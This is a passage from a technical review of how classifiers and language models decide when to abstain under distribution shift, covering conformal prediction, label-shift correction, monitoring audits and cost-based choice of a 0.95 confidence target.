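It is less clear that the full acceptance rule did enough good to justify rejecting so many more posts. With Mixtral, the simpler rule of accepting every post with an SDM score of at least 0.95 accepted 8 percent of posts, about 380, and all four conditional accuracies were between 0.96 and 0.98. The full rule accepted a subset of these posts, with an error rate of nearly 5 percent, compared with roughly 2 or 3 percent for the posts that only the simpler rule accepted. That difference could easily be chance, but on these data the full rule rejected more than three quarters of the posts that the simpler rule accepted, with no visible gain in accuracy.

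The boundary did make a difference on the fact-check statements. With Phi-3.5, the simpler rule accepted a few predictions of "false", of which only 75 percent were correct, consistent with three out of four. The full rule rejected all of these predictions.

### The fact-check run with no region

The search with Mixtral found no acceptance region for the fact-check statements at the 0.95 target, so the estimator rejected all 245 test statements (see the fourth section).

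Schmaltz also reports test results at 0.94, where the search succeeded. The estimator accepted 19 percent of the test statements with an overall accuracy of 0.96. Its predictions of "false" were right only 80 percent of the time, which fits 8 out of 10. The remaining figures imply these counts, give or take one true statement:

| | Labelled "false" | Labelled "true" | Class-conditional accuracy |
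|---|---|---|---|
| Really false | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Really true | 2 | 37 | 0.95 |
| Prediction-conditional accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | |

Both class-conditional accuracies met the 0.94 target, but the label "false" failed because few of the accepted statements were false. This is the weakness derived from the class proportions in the third section. The test set was almost evenly split, but the estimator accepted far fewer false statements than true ones.

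Ten predictions are too few to measure accuracy well. A label with a true accuracy of 0.94 would be right on 8 or fewer of 10 predictions about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent limits on the accuracy of the label "false" run from about 0.49 to 0.96, so it could have been nearly as good as the target or no better than a coin toss. A developer who needed reliable predictions of "false" would have to label many more statements, because only about 4 percent of the statements in this test received that prediction.

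Schmaltz gives the 0.94 results for reference, not as a success at 0.95. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about lowering the target slightly when the search fails. At 0.94, accuracy on the calibration split was 0.99 for each predicted label, which gave no sign of trouble.

### Where a plain threshold did better

A simple rule can still meet the 0.95 target on shifted data. Schmaltz also scrambled the word order of the 1,583 film reviews in the test set, keeping their original labels. With Phi-3.5 and an ordinary layer, the softmax threshold accepted about a quarter of the scrambled reviews, and all four conditional accuracies were 0.97 or 0.98. The SDM estimator accepted less than 1 percent. Words such as "dreadful" indicate a review's tone in any order, so scrambling changed the inputs drastically but made few of them unpredictable.

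The developer couldn't have relied on this, because with Mixtral the same softmax rule was right on only 83 percent of the scrambled positive reviews it accepted. The SDM estimator's rejections discarded some correct answers in one case and prevented errors in the other, and the developer couldn't have told the two cases apart from unlabelled data alone.

The comparisons also don't include any method built specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs. The baselines are softmax thresholds, temperature scaling, conformal sets and Bayesian layers. A simple detector that could tell film reviews from social media posts would also have rejected nearly every post. The experiments show that the SDM estimator abstains more reliably than these calibration methods, but not that it is the best way to decide when to abstain.

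### What other groups found

Other groups have studied how well confidence scores rank cases after a shift. Ranking is a slightly different question from whether a fixed 0.95 threshold keeps its accuracy, but it helps explain the failures.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the selective-classification gap, the shortfall from a perfect ranking, under three kinds of shift. They sheared, rotated or moved the points in two moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They then corrupted the CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing severity. For the third shift, they used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, with test images from a different hospital system than the training images.

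In each case, accuracy on the accepted set fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the shift became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The Camelyon17 result matters most here because its shift was not artificial. The experiments don't apply a fixed 0.95 target or report accuracy by label, so they can't show whether a given classifier would have met Schmaltz's standard.

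The gap can widen even when the scores rank cases as well as before. Suppose a classifier's scores are useless, so that it accepts a random half of the cases. If it is right on 95 percent of all cases, its accuracy on the accepted half is 0.95. A perfect ranking would give 1.00, so the gap is 0.05. If a shift lowers the classifier's overall accuracy to 70 percent and the scores are still useless, the gap grows to 0.30.

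Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, used a measure that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that shift can damage calibration, especially after corrections such as temperature scaling, and Cattelan and Silva wanted to know whether the same was true of selective classification. They tested 84 image classifiers on ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet set, and a smaller selection of them on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption.

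Even on this measure, all the classifiers did worse under shift. But less accurate classifiers also ranked their answers less well on ordinary photographs, and when Cattelan and Silva plotted ranking quality against accuracy, the shifted results followed the same trend. They concluded that the classifiers' drop in accuracy explained the apparent lack of robustness in the ranking.

Their figures for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, show what this means for the acceptance rate. The network was right on 80.8 percent of ordinary photographs. Cattelan and Silva calculated the largest share of shifted photographs it could accept while keeping that accuracy:

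| Test photographs | Accuracy with no abstentions | Accepted, softmax score | Accepted, tuned score | Accepted, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Corrupted, level 2 of 5 | 58.9% | 52% | 59% | 73% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. The tuned score comes from rescaling the network's raw scores with a setting chosen on ordinary photographs. It kept its advantage when the test data shifted.

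So rejecting a quarter to a half of the photographs was often enough to recover the original accuracy. However, finding the right acceptance rate required labels for the shifted photographs. A developer without those labels would keep the old threshold, and these results don't show how accurate the accepted answers would then be.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Schmaltz's first experiment. On film reviews, the softmax threshold cut the error rate by about two thirds, from 3.2 percent of all answers to 1.1 percent of accepted ones. On posts, the error rate without abstentions was 30.7 percent. If the threshold had again cut the error rate by two thirds, accuracy on the accepted posts would have been about 0.89, but it was 0.86. Most of the fall from 0.99 therefore came from the classifier's lower accuracy on posts, and only a few points came from a less effective threshold.

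This probably understates the damage to the ranking, because the classifier accepted only 46 percent of the posts, compared with 87 percent of the reviews, and a stricter selection should remove a larger share of the errors. It also applies only to overall accuracy. Accepted positive posts were labelled correctly less often than positive posts in general, so for these posts a high score had become a sign that the label was more likely to be wrong. A decline in the classifier's own accuracy can't explain that.

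## What can detect or repair the failure?

A developer who ran the film-review classifier on social media posts would have had thousands of new inputs but no labels for them. Which repairs are possible depends on what else the developer knows or is willing to assume:

| What the developer has | Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs without labels | Reweighting by label | Each class looks the same as before |
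| New inputs without labels | Weighted conformal prediction | A given input has the same chance of each label as before |
| A limit on the size of the shift | Robust conformal prediction | The limit is right |
| A label soon after every prediction | Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing about the data |
| A large batch of new inputs | Learning with rejection | The labelling rule is learnable and has not changed |
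| Labels for a random sample of accepted answers | Sequential monitoring | The sample is random and the labels are current |

### Reweighting for label shift

Under label shift, a developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct the old scores with the Bayes' rule adjustment from the sixth section. If the weight w(y) is class y's new frequency divided by its old one, and s(y) is the old score, the corrected score is

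w(y) s(y) / Σ w(k) s(k), summed over all labels k

Suppose the two classes were equally common in the calibration split, and class 1 now makes up 5 percent of cases. The weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for class 1 and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for class 0. A prediction of class 1 with a score of 0.97 becomes

(0.97 × 0.1) / (0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 1.9) = 0.63

To reach 0.95 after the correction, a prediction of class 1 needs an old score of about 0.997.

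Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the same formula holds for any group of cases defined by their scores. The developer can therefore use it to predict the sixth section's fall from 97 to 63 percent and to correct prediction-conditional accuracy, even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

The correction can lower class-conditional accuracy, though, which is the other half of the standard. A class 0 prediction with an old score of 0.5 now has a corrected score of 0.95, so the classifier would start accepting completely ambiguous cases and label them all class 0. The class 1 cases among them would all be errors. Keeping the old threshold for class 0 avoids this but may not be enough. For example, a classifier might have accepted 240 class 1 cases and labeled 233 of them correctly. If only 100 of the 233 reach the new threshold of 0.997 and the 7 errors are still accepted, class-conditional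 accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.93. The developer can check for this on the old calibration split, because label shift doesn't affect class-conditional accuracy.

The new frequencies have to be estimated from unlabelled data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two established ways to do this. One inverts the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each label to cases of each class. If the classifier labels 97 percent of each class correctly and gives the label "class 1" to 7.7 percent of new cases, the share of class 1 is (0.077 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03), or 5 percent.

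The second is an expectation-maximization algorithm, which starts from a guess at the frequencies, corrects every new case's scores with the formula above, averages the corrected scores to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. It was the more accurate method in earlier comparisons, but it requires accurate probabilities for every label, which is a stronger requirement than accurate confidence in the top label. Zhang and colleagues' own method, LEIP, first estimates the frequencies from the most confident predictions, then goes through the rest in decreasing order of confidence, updating the frequencies after each one. It requires the corrected top label to be right but doesn't require exact probabilities, and it beat expectation-maximization on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

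Large weights magnify small calibration errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the error after correction by a multiple of the error before it, and the multiple grows with the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is 19 in the example. If the true accuracy on the calibration split were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected figure would be 0.56 instead of 0.63.

The more serious danger is that the shift isn't a label shift. In Schmaltz's first experiment, the ordinary classifier was right on 97 percent of film reviews and labelled 80 percent of the social media posts negative. If it was equally accurate on both classes of review, inverting the confusion matrix would give an estimate that 82 percent of the posts were negative, when the true share was 50 percent. The correction would then have raised the scores of negative predictions, which is where the classifier had gone wrong. An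 impossible estimate, such as a negative frequency, would be a useful warning, but 82 percent looks plausible, so a developer can't count on getting one.

### Weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift

Covariate shift calls for a weight on each input instead of each label. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common the input x is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every calibration case an equal say in the threshold. The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

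w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new case's own share goes to an infinite value of V, the measure of how badly a label fits, and the threshold is the 0.95 quantile of this weighted list. If the ratio is known exactly, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 0.95 under the new distribution.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio, which is sufficient for the method.

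Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a 90 percent target. After they shifted the inputs, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 82.2 percent of the time. Weighted ranges contained it 90.8 percent of the time with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated weights.

The developer can also use the same weights to estimate accuracy on the accepted set directly, without new labels. The estimate is the total weight of the accepted calibration cases that were right divided by the total weight of all accepted calibration cases, either overall or within any of the 2C groups. For the classifier of geography and contract law statements, the estimate would fall to 92.8 percent when contract law grows to four fifths of the accepted set.

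Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted cases do most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

Suppose new statements are half geography and half contract law. Here is what happens with 1,000 calibration statements:

| Contract law statements in the calibration split | Weight of each | Weight of each geography statement | Effective sample size |
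|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.56 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |

In the last row, a new contract law statement carries 50/1,050 of the total weight, or 4.8 percent. If its share exceeded 5 percent, the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every label, so the classifier would have to abstain. Abstaining is a sensible way to fail, but it depends on the estimated weight being right.

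The rule of thumb can also be too optimistic. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies how far coverage can fall short for the one calibration split a developer has. In the main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the old data and about 1 percent of the new, so its weight is about 21. With 10,000 calibration cases, the rule of thumb gives an effective size of about 8,300. In earlier guarantees, the number of cases was divided by the largest weight, which gives about 480. Pournaderi instead divides by the average weight among the 5 percent of new cases with the highest weights, which is 5.2, and gets about 1,900. The gap between 1,900 and 8,300 matters if the classifier's errors fall mostly in the subgroup, and they may well do so because the model saw so little of it in training.

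Weighting can't help with an input that has no counterpart in the old data, because the ratio is then infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues had this problem even with only five input variables. One of their estimators gave about 2 percent of cases a probability of 1 of being new, so they had to cap its probabilities at 0.99. Schmaltz's experiments represent each text with 6,144 numbers, so a classifier could probably separate film reviews from social media posts almost perfectly, and the weights would be useless.

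Pampari and Ermon apply the same weights to recalibration. They reduce the problem by estimating the ratio from features inside a network trained to make old and new inputs look alike, which makes the weights less extreme. But if the features leave out a detail that affects the label, inputs with the same features can have different label probabilities in the old data than in the new, and the covariate-shift assumption then fails.

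### Robust conformal prediction

Sometimes the developer has no new data yet and can only guess how different it will be. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a stated distance of the old one. They prove that the worst-case threshold is just an ordinary quantile at a higher level. If the developer uses level β and measures distance by the chi-squared divergence (half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1), then after a shift of size ρ coverage is at least

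β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

apart from a small correction for the finite calibration split. To keep 0.95 coverage after a shift of 0.01, the developer has to use the 0.973 quantile. For a shift of 0.1 it is the 0.991 quantile.

For total variation distance, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the simpler rule from the sixth section, that coverage is at least β − r after a shift of size r. To keep 0.95 coverage after a 1 percent shift, a developer needs the 0.96 quantile. To keep it after a 5 percent shift, every set must include every label, so the model never answers.

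The quantile needed for protection depends heavily on the choice of distance. Pournaderi's subgroup shift has a total variation distance of about 0.01 and a chi-squared divergence, on this scale, of about 0.1. Protecting against all shifts of that size requires the 0.96 quantile under total variation and the 0.991 quantile under chi-squared. Both are valid, but the 0.991 quantile also guards against many worse shifts that the developer may have no reason to expect.

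Higher quantiles put more labels in each set, so fewer sets contain exactly one label. For a selective classifier, a higher threshold means accepting fewer statements, and the bound a − ε/c in the sixth section shows how much protection that adds. In the first section's invented table, accuracy is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.95 for shifts of up to 0.5 percent with a threshold of 0.90, and up to 0.8 percent with a threshold of 0.99. By raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99, the developer would give up 300 of the 500 accepted statements to protect against another 0.3 percent of shift.

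Cauchois and colleagues report a smaller increase in set size on photographs. They calibrated a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on newer photographs collected in the same way. Ordinary conformal sets had 0.88 coverage instead of 0.95. On a similar replacement for ImageNet, coverage was 0.80 instead of 0.90. Their robust sets covered the correct label more often in both tests and weren't much larger on average. But a small increase in average size can still mean a substantial loss of answers. If every set has one or two labels and a classifier answers only when there is one, an increase in average size from 1.0 to 1.1 means that it goes from answering every case to abstaining on a tenth of them.

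The weak point is the guess about ρ. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration split for large regions with poor coverage and choosing ρ so that coverage holds there too. They call this a heuristic, and it can't account for kinds of input missing from the split. If the guess is too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. A developer who prepares for a shift of 0.01 and faces one of 0.1 still has coverage of at least 0.90, compared with 0.85 with no preparation.

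### Adaptive conformal inference

If the correct label arrives soon after each prediction, the developer can stop guessing about the shift and react to it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method's allowed miss rate after every case. Write mₜ for the miss rate used at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if not. For a 0.95 target the update is

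mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + γ(0.05 − errₜ)

Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. Each miss lowers m by 0.00475, which makes the next sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen hits undo one miss, so m has no overall drift when exactly 5% of sets miss.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, which could even come from an adversary. After T cases, the share of misses differs from 0.05 by at most

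(max(m₁, 1 − m₁) + γ) / (γT)

If m starts at 0.05, the bound is 191/T. After 1,000 cases it still allows a miss rate as high as 24 percent, and it guarantees a rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,100 cases.

The method often does better in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90 percent target and measured coverage over two-year windows. For Fannie Mae, a fixed miss rate led to poor coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

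The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If 5 percent of the questions are on contract law and the rest are on geography, a system that misses every contract law question and covers every geography question satisfies it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and removes the earlier requirement to know the size of the shift. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it uses past data in order to adapt faster. It keeps the long-run guarantee because the update for m is the same.

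When the data aren't shifting, controlling the average too tightly makes coverage at individual steps worse. In 10,000 independent cases, the total for a method with exactly a 5 percent chance of missing each time would still vary by about 22 misses by chance. A rule that keeps the total closer than that forces the method to make later sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove how tight the rule can be before this happens. If the amount by which the average may stray after T steps shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the rule on every sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. If it shrinks faster, coverage at individual steps has to get worse. Their method follows split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the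 total is about to leave the permitted range.

A selective classifier faces two further obstacles. First, the labels that arrive in normal use often leave out the statements the classifier accepts, because people review only the ones it rejects. Second, if the developer counts an abstention as a set with both labels, all the misses fall on the answered cases, so the gap between coverage and accuracy described in the third section remains.

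### Learning with rejection on arbitrary test data

The SDM estimator rejects unfamiliar inputs by comparing each one with the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove what rejection can achieve when the learner also sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs. They call the problem PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which may be completely different. The learner succeeds if, with high probability,

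(share of P it rejects) + (share of Q it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε

The definition limits rejections only on data from the training distribution P, because rejecting everything may be the right decision on the test distribution Q. The share of Q that the learner rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

The Rejectron algorithm trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for a second one of the same type that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. The training data can't determine which classifier is right where the two disagree, so Rejectron rejects those inputs and repeats the search.

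Examining test inputs as a batch can catch an attack that no case-by-case rule can. In the sixth section's example, someone found a wording that the classifier wrongly accepted and used it repeatedly. Each copy looks normal on its own, but together the copies form a dense cluster in a region with little training data, where a rival classifier can disagree with the original. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters by repeating a classifier's errors many times in the test set. In another test, they mixed capitals into the test data for a classifier trained on lower-case letters. A variant of the algorithm kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated errors and the capitals.

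The conditions are demanding. The labelling rule must stay the same, which excludes concept shift, and in the main theorem it must belong to a known class of rules. The achievable ε shrinks like √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the class and n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a class with d = 1,000 needs about 400,000 examples for ε = 0.05, compared with 20,000 when the test data match the training data. If even the best rule errs on 1 percent of both distributions, the lowest combined rate of errors and rejections that can be guaranteed is on the order of 10 percent. The error is also measured as a share of all test cases, so if the classifier accepts one case in ten, an ε of 0.01 allows a tenth of its answers to be wrong.

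Later work has mostly tried to make such learners faster and more flexible. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) places the computational difficulty of PQ learning between that of learning a rule that fits the labels perfectly and that of learning the best available rule when none does. Another approach, which is easier to compute, accepts or rejects the entire test set. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that earlier versions of this approach could reject everything over a tiny shift. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates the two approaches by dividing the inputs into regions, each with its own classifier.

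*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the developer balance errors against rejections by choosing a number R. The learner rejects at most about 1/R of data that resembles the training data, and its error bound includes R times its training error. With R = 20, it would reject at most about 5 percent of such data, but a training error of 0.1 percent would add 2 percentage points to the bound. Such methods are still far from certifying a 0.95 target for a large language model. The more practical lesson is that a batch of unlabelled test inputs can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single input.

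### Monitoring

Even with these methods, the developer still needs to check whether accepted answers are still right, most directly by having people label a random sample of them. A fixed test like the one in the fifth section is valid for a single use. If the developer repeats it every week at the 5 percent level, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

A sequential test allows a check after every label. The developer starts a running score at 1, doubles it for each wrong answer in the audit, and multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 (about 0.947) for each right one. These factors compare an error rate of 10 percent with the permitted 5 percent. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the average factor is

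0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the audit runs. The developer raises the alarm at 20. If the error rate is really 10 percent, this takes roughly 160 audited answers on average. At 1,000 accepted answers a day and an audit of 2 percent, that is about eight days.

Checking index-conditional calibration requires a separate running score for each predicted label and each true label. The developer can oversample a rare predicted label because predictions are known before the audit. True labels aren't known until the audit, so the developer can't oversample a rare one. If class 1 makes up a tenth of the accepted set, detecting the same problem in that class would take about 1,600 random audits.

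A long period with few errors also makes this test slow to react. If the error rate is 2 percent for 500 audited answers and then jumps to 10 percent, the score will typically have fallen so low that it takes more than 1,000 further answers to reach 20. A common fix, called CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then eventually occur, so the developer sets a higher limit. With a limit of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 audited answers apart on average, and a jump to 10 percent takes around 350 answers to detect.

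Tests on inputs alone take much less work. The developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and see whether it does better than chance on held-out cases. If half of 200 held-out cases are new, guessing would identify 120 or more correctly only about 0.3 percent of the time. Monitoring the acceptance rate is even simpler, and it would have revealed the shift in Schmaltz's results with Phi-3.5. The estimator accepted 31 percent of the true and false statements in the calibration split but only 12 percent of those in the test set, or about 30 statements instead of an expected 76.

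Yet all of those accepted statements were labelled correctly. A change in the inputs is a reason to audit more answers, but it isn't evidence that accuracy has fallen.

A drift test can also make the opposite and worse mistake of missing a failure. As the sixth section explained, a concept shift can leave the inputs, the scores and the acceptance rate unchanged. A drift test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will then raise the alarm 5 percent of the time, as if nothing had happened, and more unlabelled data won't improve it. Only new labels based on current information can reveal the change. An auditor who checked "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" against a 2019 encyclopaedia would have marked the classifier's outdated answer as correct.

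## How should a 0.95 target be chosen and read?

An audit compares the share of a classifier's accepted answers that are wrong with the 5 percent that a 0.95 target permits. That figure probably owes more to habit than to any estimate of how much harm errors do. The habit goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) recommended 5 percent as a convenient limit for judging whether a result is significant. Fisher's 5 percent is the chance that, when there is no real effect, a result on a bell curve will fall about two standard deviations or more from the mean. His reasoning has no bearing on what share of accepted answers should be allowed to be wrong.

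Schmaltz uses 0.95 in all the main experiments of *Activations*, and *Universal Verification* treats the target as a decision that people make outside model development. This is reasonable, because neither the model nor the calibration split contains information about how much an error matters.

### Deriving the target from costs

The standard method is Chow's rule, named after the engineer who proposed the reject option in 1957. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs A and an error costs L. If the label has a probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)L on average. The classifier should answer if this is no more than A, which means

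p ≥ 1 − A/L

A threshold of 0.95 therefore fits cases where an error does 20 times as much harm as an abstention. If a person needs one minute to check a statement, 0.95 fits errors that take about 20 minutes to fix. The threshold is 0.80 for errors that take 5 minutes to fix and 0.99 for errors that take 100 minutes.

Lin and colleagues cite another of Chow's results, that if the scores are true probabilities, a threshold on the highest one gives the fewest rejections for any error rate. Real scores are rarely that accurate, but a developer with labelled data can apply the costs without trusting the scores. Here are the total costs, in minutes, for the 1,000 invented statements from the first section:

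| Threshold | Wrong labels accepted | Left to the person | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 140 | 0 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.80 | 49 | 300 | 545 | 790 | 1,280 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 800 | 810 | 820 | 840 |

The threshold that minimizes total time rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99 as each error takes up more time. In the last column it is 0.99, even though a threshold of 0.90 already gives 96 percent accuracy, which meets the 0.95 target. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 adds 300 statements, of which only 282 (94 percent) are right. The 18 errors take up 360 minutes, whereas a person could have checked all 300 statements in 300 minutes.

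An abstention can also lead to an error, because the person who takes over may mislabel the case. If they mislabel 2 percent of the cases they check, the expected loss from an abstention is A + 0.02L, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. People probably make more mistakes on cases that are hard for a classifier, which would lower the threshold further.

### One case and the average

Chow's rule applies to each case separately, while a test of index-conditional calibration measures averages over groups. Suppose a classifier has a 0.99 chance of being right on each of 90 cases and a 0.60 chance on each of 10 others, and it accepts them all. The average is 0.951, so the accepted set meets the target, but under Chow's rule the classifier should have rejected the 10 less certain cases.

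If a check costs 1 and an error costs 20, accepting those ten cases costs 80 on average, while having a person check them would cost 10. The whole accepted set of 100 cases costs 98 on average, only 2 less than having a person check every case. If the classifier had rejected the ten and left them to a person, the total would have been 28.

At this cost ratio, using the classifier on any accepted set with an accuracy of exactly 0.95 costs as much as having a person do all the work. An average accuracy of 0.95 is therefore the break-even point, and the savings come from accuracy above it.

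The definition requires every accepted case to have a score of at least 0.95, and accurate scores would exclude the ten. However, an estimator might give them 0.97 by mistake, and the group averages wouldn't reveal it. A developer can check for this by counting errors separately among the accepted cases closest to the threshold. If those are right only 80 percent of the time, the threshold is too low, whatever the overall accuracy.

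### Targets stated in the question

Researchers who test language models have arrived at the same rule from a different direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that each test question should tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

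p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19. Chow's rule gives 20 because it measures the cost of an error from a right answer instead of from an abstention. A wrong answer scores 19 points less than an abstention, which scores 1 point less than a right answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school exams already work this way. The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, which makes the threshold 0.2, the same as the chance of guessing correctly.

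Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which amounts to a threshold of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers argue that such tests reward unwarranted guessing. A developer who picks the model with the highest benchmark accuracy may therefore be picking one that guesses freely.

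A model won't necessarily meet the target it is given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines why an earlier attempt to train a model to follow stated targets failed. The usual training method has a model answer the same question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and the other two are "I don't know". The wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 (for a target of 0.50) or 19 (for a target of 0.95). The model therefore can't learn from these answers that the higher target calls for more caution.

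He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because the huge penalties at those targets would otherwise have made training unstable. With these changes, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, nine percentage points below the target.

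In theory there should be no shortfall, because a model that answered only when its true chance of being right was above 0.9 would also have an average accuracy above 0.9. He and colleagues point out that this describes ideal behaviour and is "not an empirical guarantee", because the model's estimate of its own chances may be wrong. The results were better on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where accuracy generally met or exceeded targets of up to 0.95, which is higher than any used in training. A user who writes "be at least 95 percent sure" in a prompt should therefore treat the number as a request and measure the model's actual accuracy.

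### A different target for each label

A single target assumes that all errors cost the same, which is often false in medicine. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, use the expected loss of a prediction instead. If ℓ(ŷ, k) is the cost of predicting ŷ when the correct label is k, the expected loss for input x is

g(x) = Σ ℓ(ŷ, k) × P(y = k | x), summed over all labels k

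The system passes the case to a person if g(x) is too high.

Suppose that, compared with having a doctor check the case, calling an ill patient healthy is 100 times as bad and calling a healthy patient ill is 10 times as bad. The label "healthy" is worth giving without a check only if its probability is at least 0.99, while 0.90 is enough for "ill". A classifier with a target of 0.95 for both labels would accept some "healthy" predictions that are too risky and reject some "ill" predictions that are worth making. Setting a separate target for each predicted label solves this.

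With three or more labels, even separate targets for each label can fail. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cold" a probability of 0.96. If the other 0.04 is on flu, and missing flu carries a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.2 and the classifier should answer. If the 0.04 is on meningitis, and missing meningitis carries a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 40 and a doctor should see the patient. The label and its score are the same in both cases, so the decision has to use the probabilities of the other labels too.

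Those label probabilities may be worth estimating even if the developer only wants the expected loss. Using CIFAR-10 photographs, Vasilyev and colleagues compared computing the loss from estimated label probabilities with training a second model to predict the loss directly. For their weakest classifier, which had an average loss of 1.30, the best estimate computed from label probabilities had an average error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best direct prediction.

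Lin and colleagues set limits by true label instead, which matters when one class is much harder than the rest. Their example is N1, a sleep stage that is difficult to recognise from brain recordings but important to doctors. A classifier can meet a single overall error limit by rejecting most N1 recordings and answering the easy ones. With separate limits, the developer can allow more errors on N1 to get more answers, without loosening the limit for other stages. In tests on medical data, the error rates for each class were 35 to 88 percent closer to their limits than with other methods.

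### Chains of answers

How much harm an error does also depends on how the answer is used. Schmaltz developed index-conditional calibration partly for systems in which a verified language model output triggers the next step. If each of ten steps is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

| Steps | Chance that all are right at 0.95 each | Accuracy each step needs for 0.95 overall |
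|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.997 |

Errors in a real chain are usually related. Ten steps could all succeed as often as 95 percent of the time if the same hard inputs cause all the errors, but only half the time if no two errors fall on the same input. A wrong answer early in the chain can also give the next classifier an input unlike anything in its calibration split, and its accuracy on such inputs may be well below 0.95.

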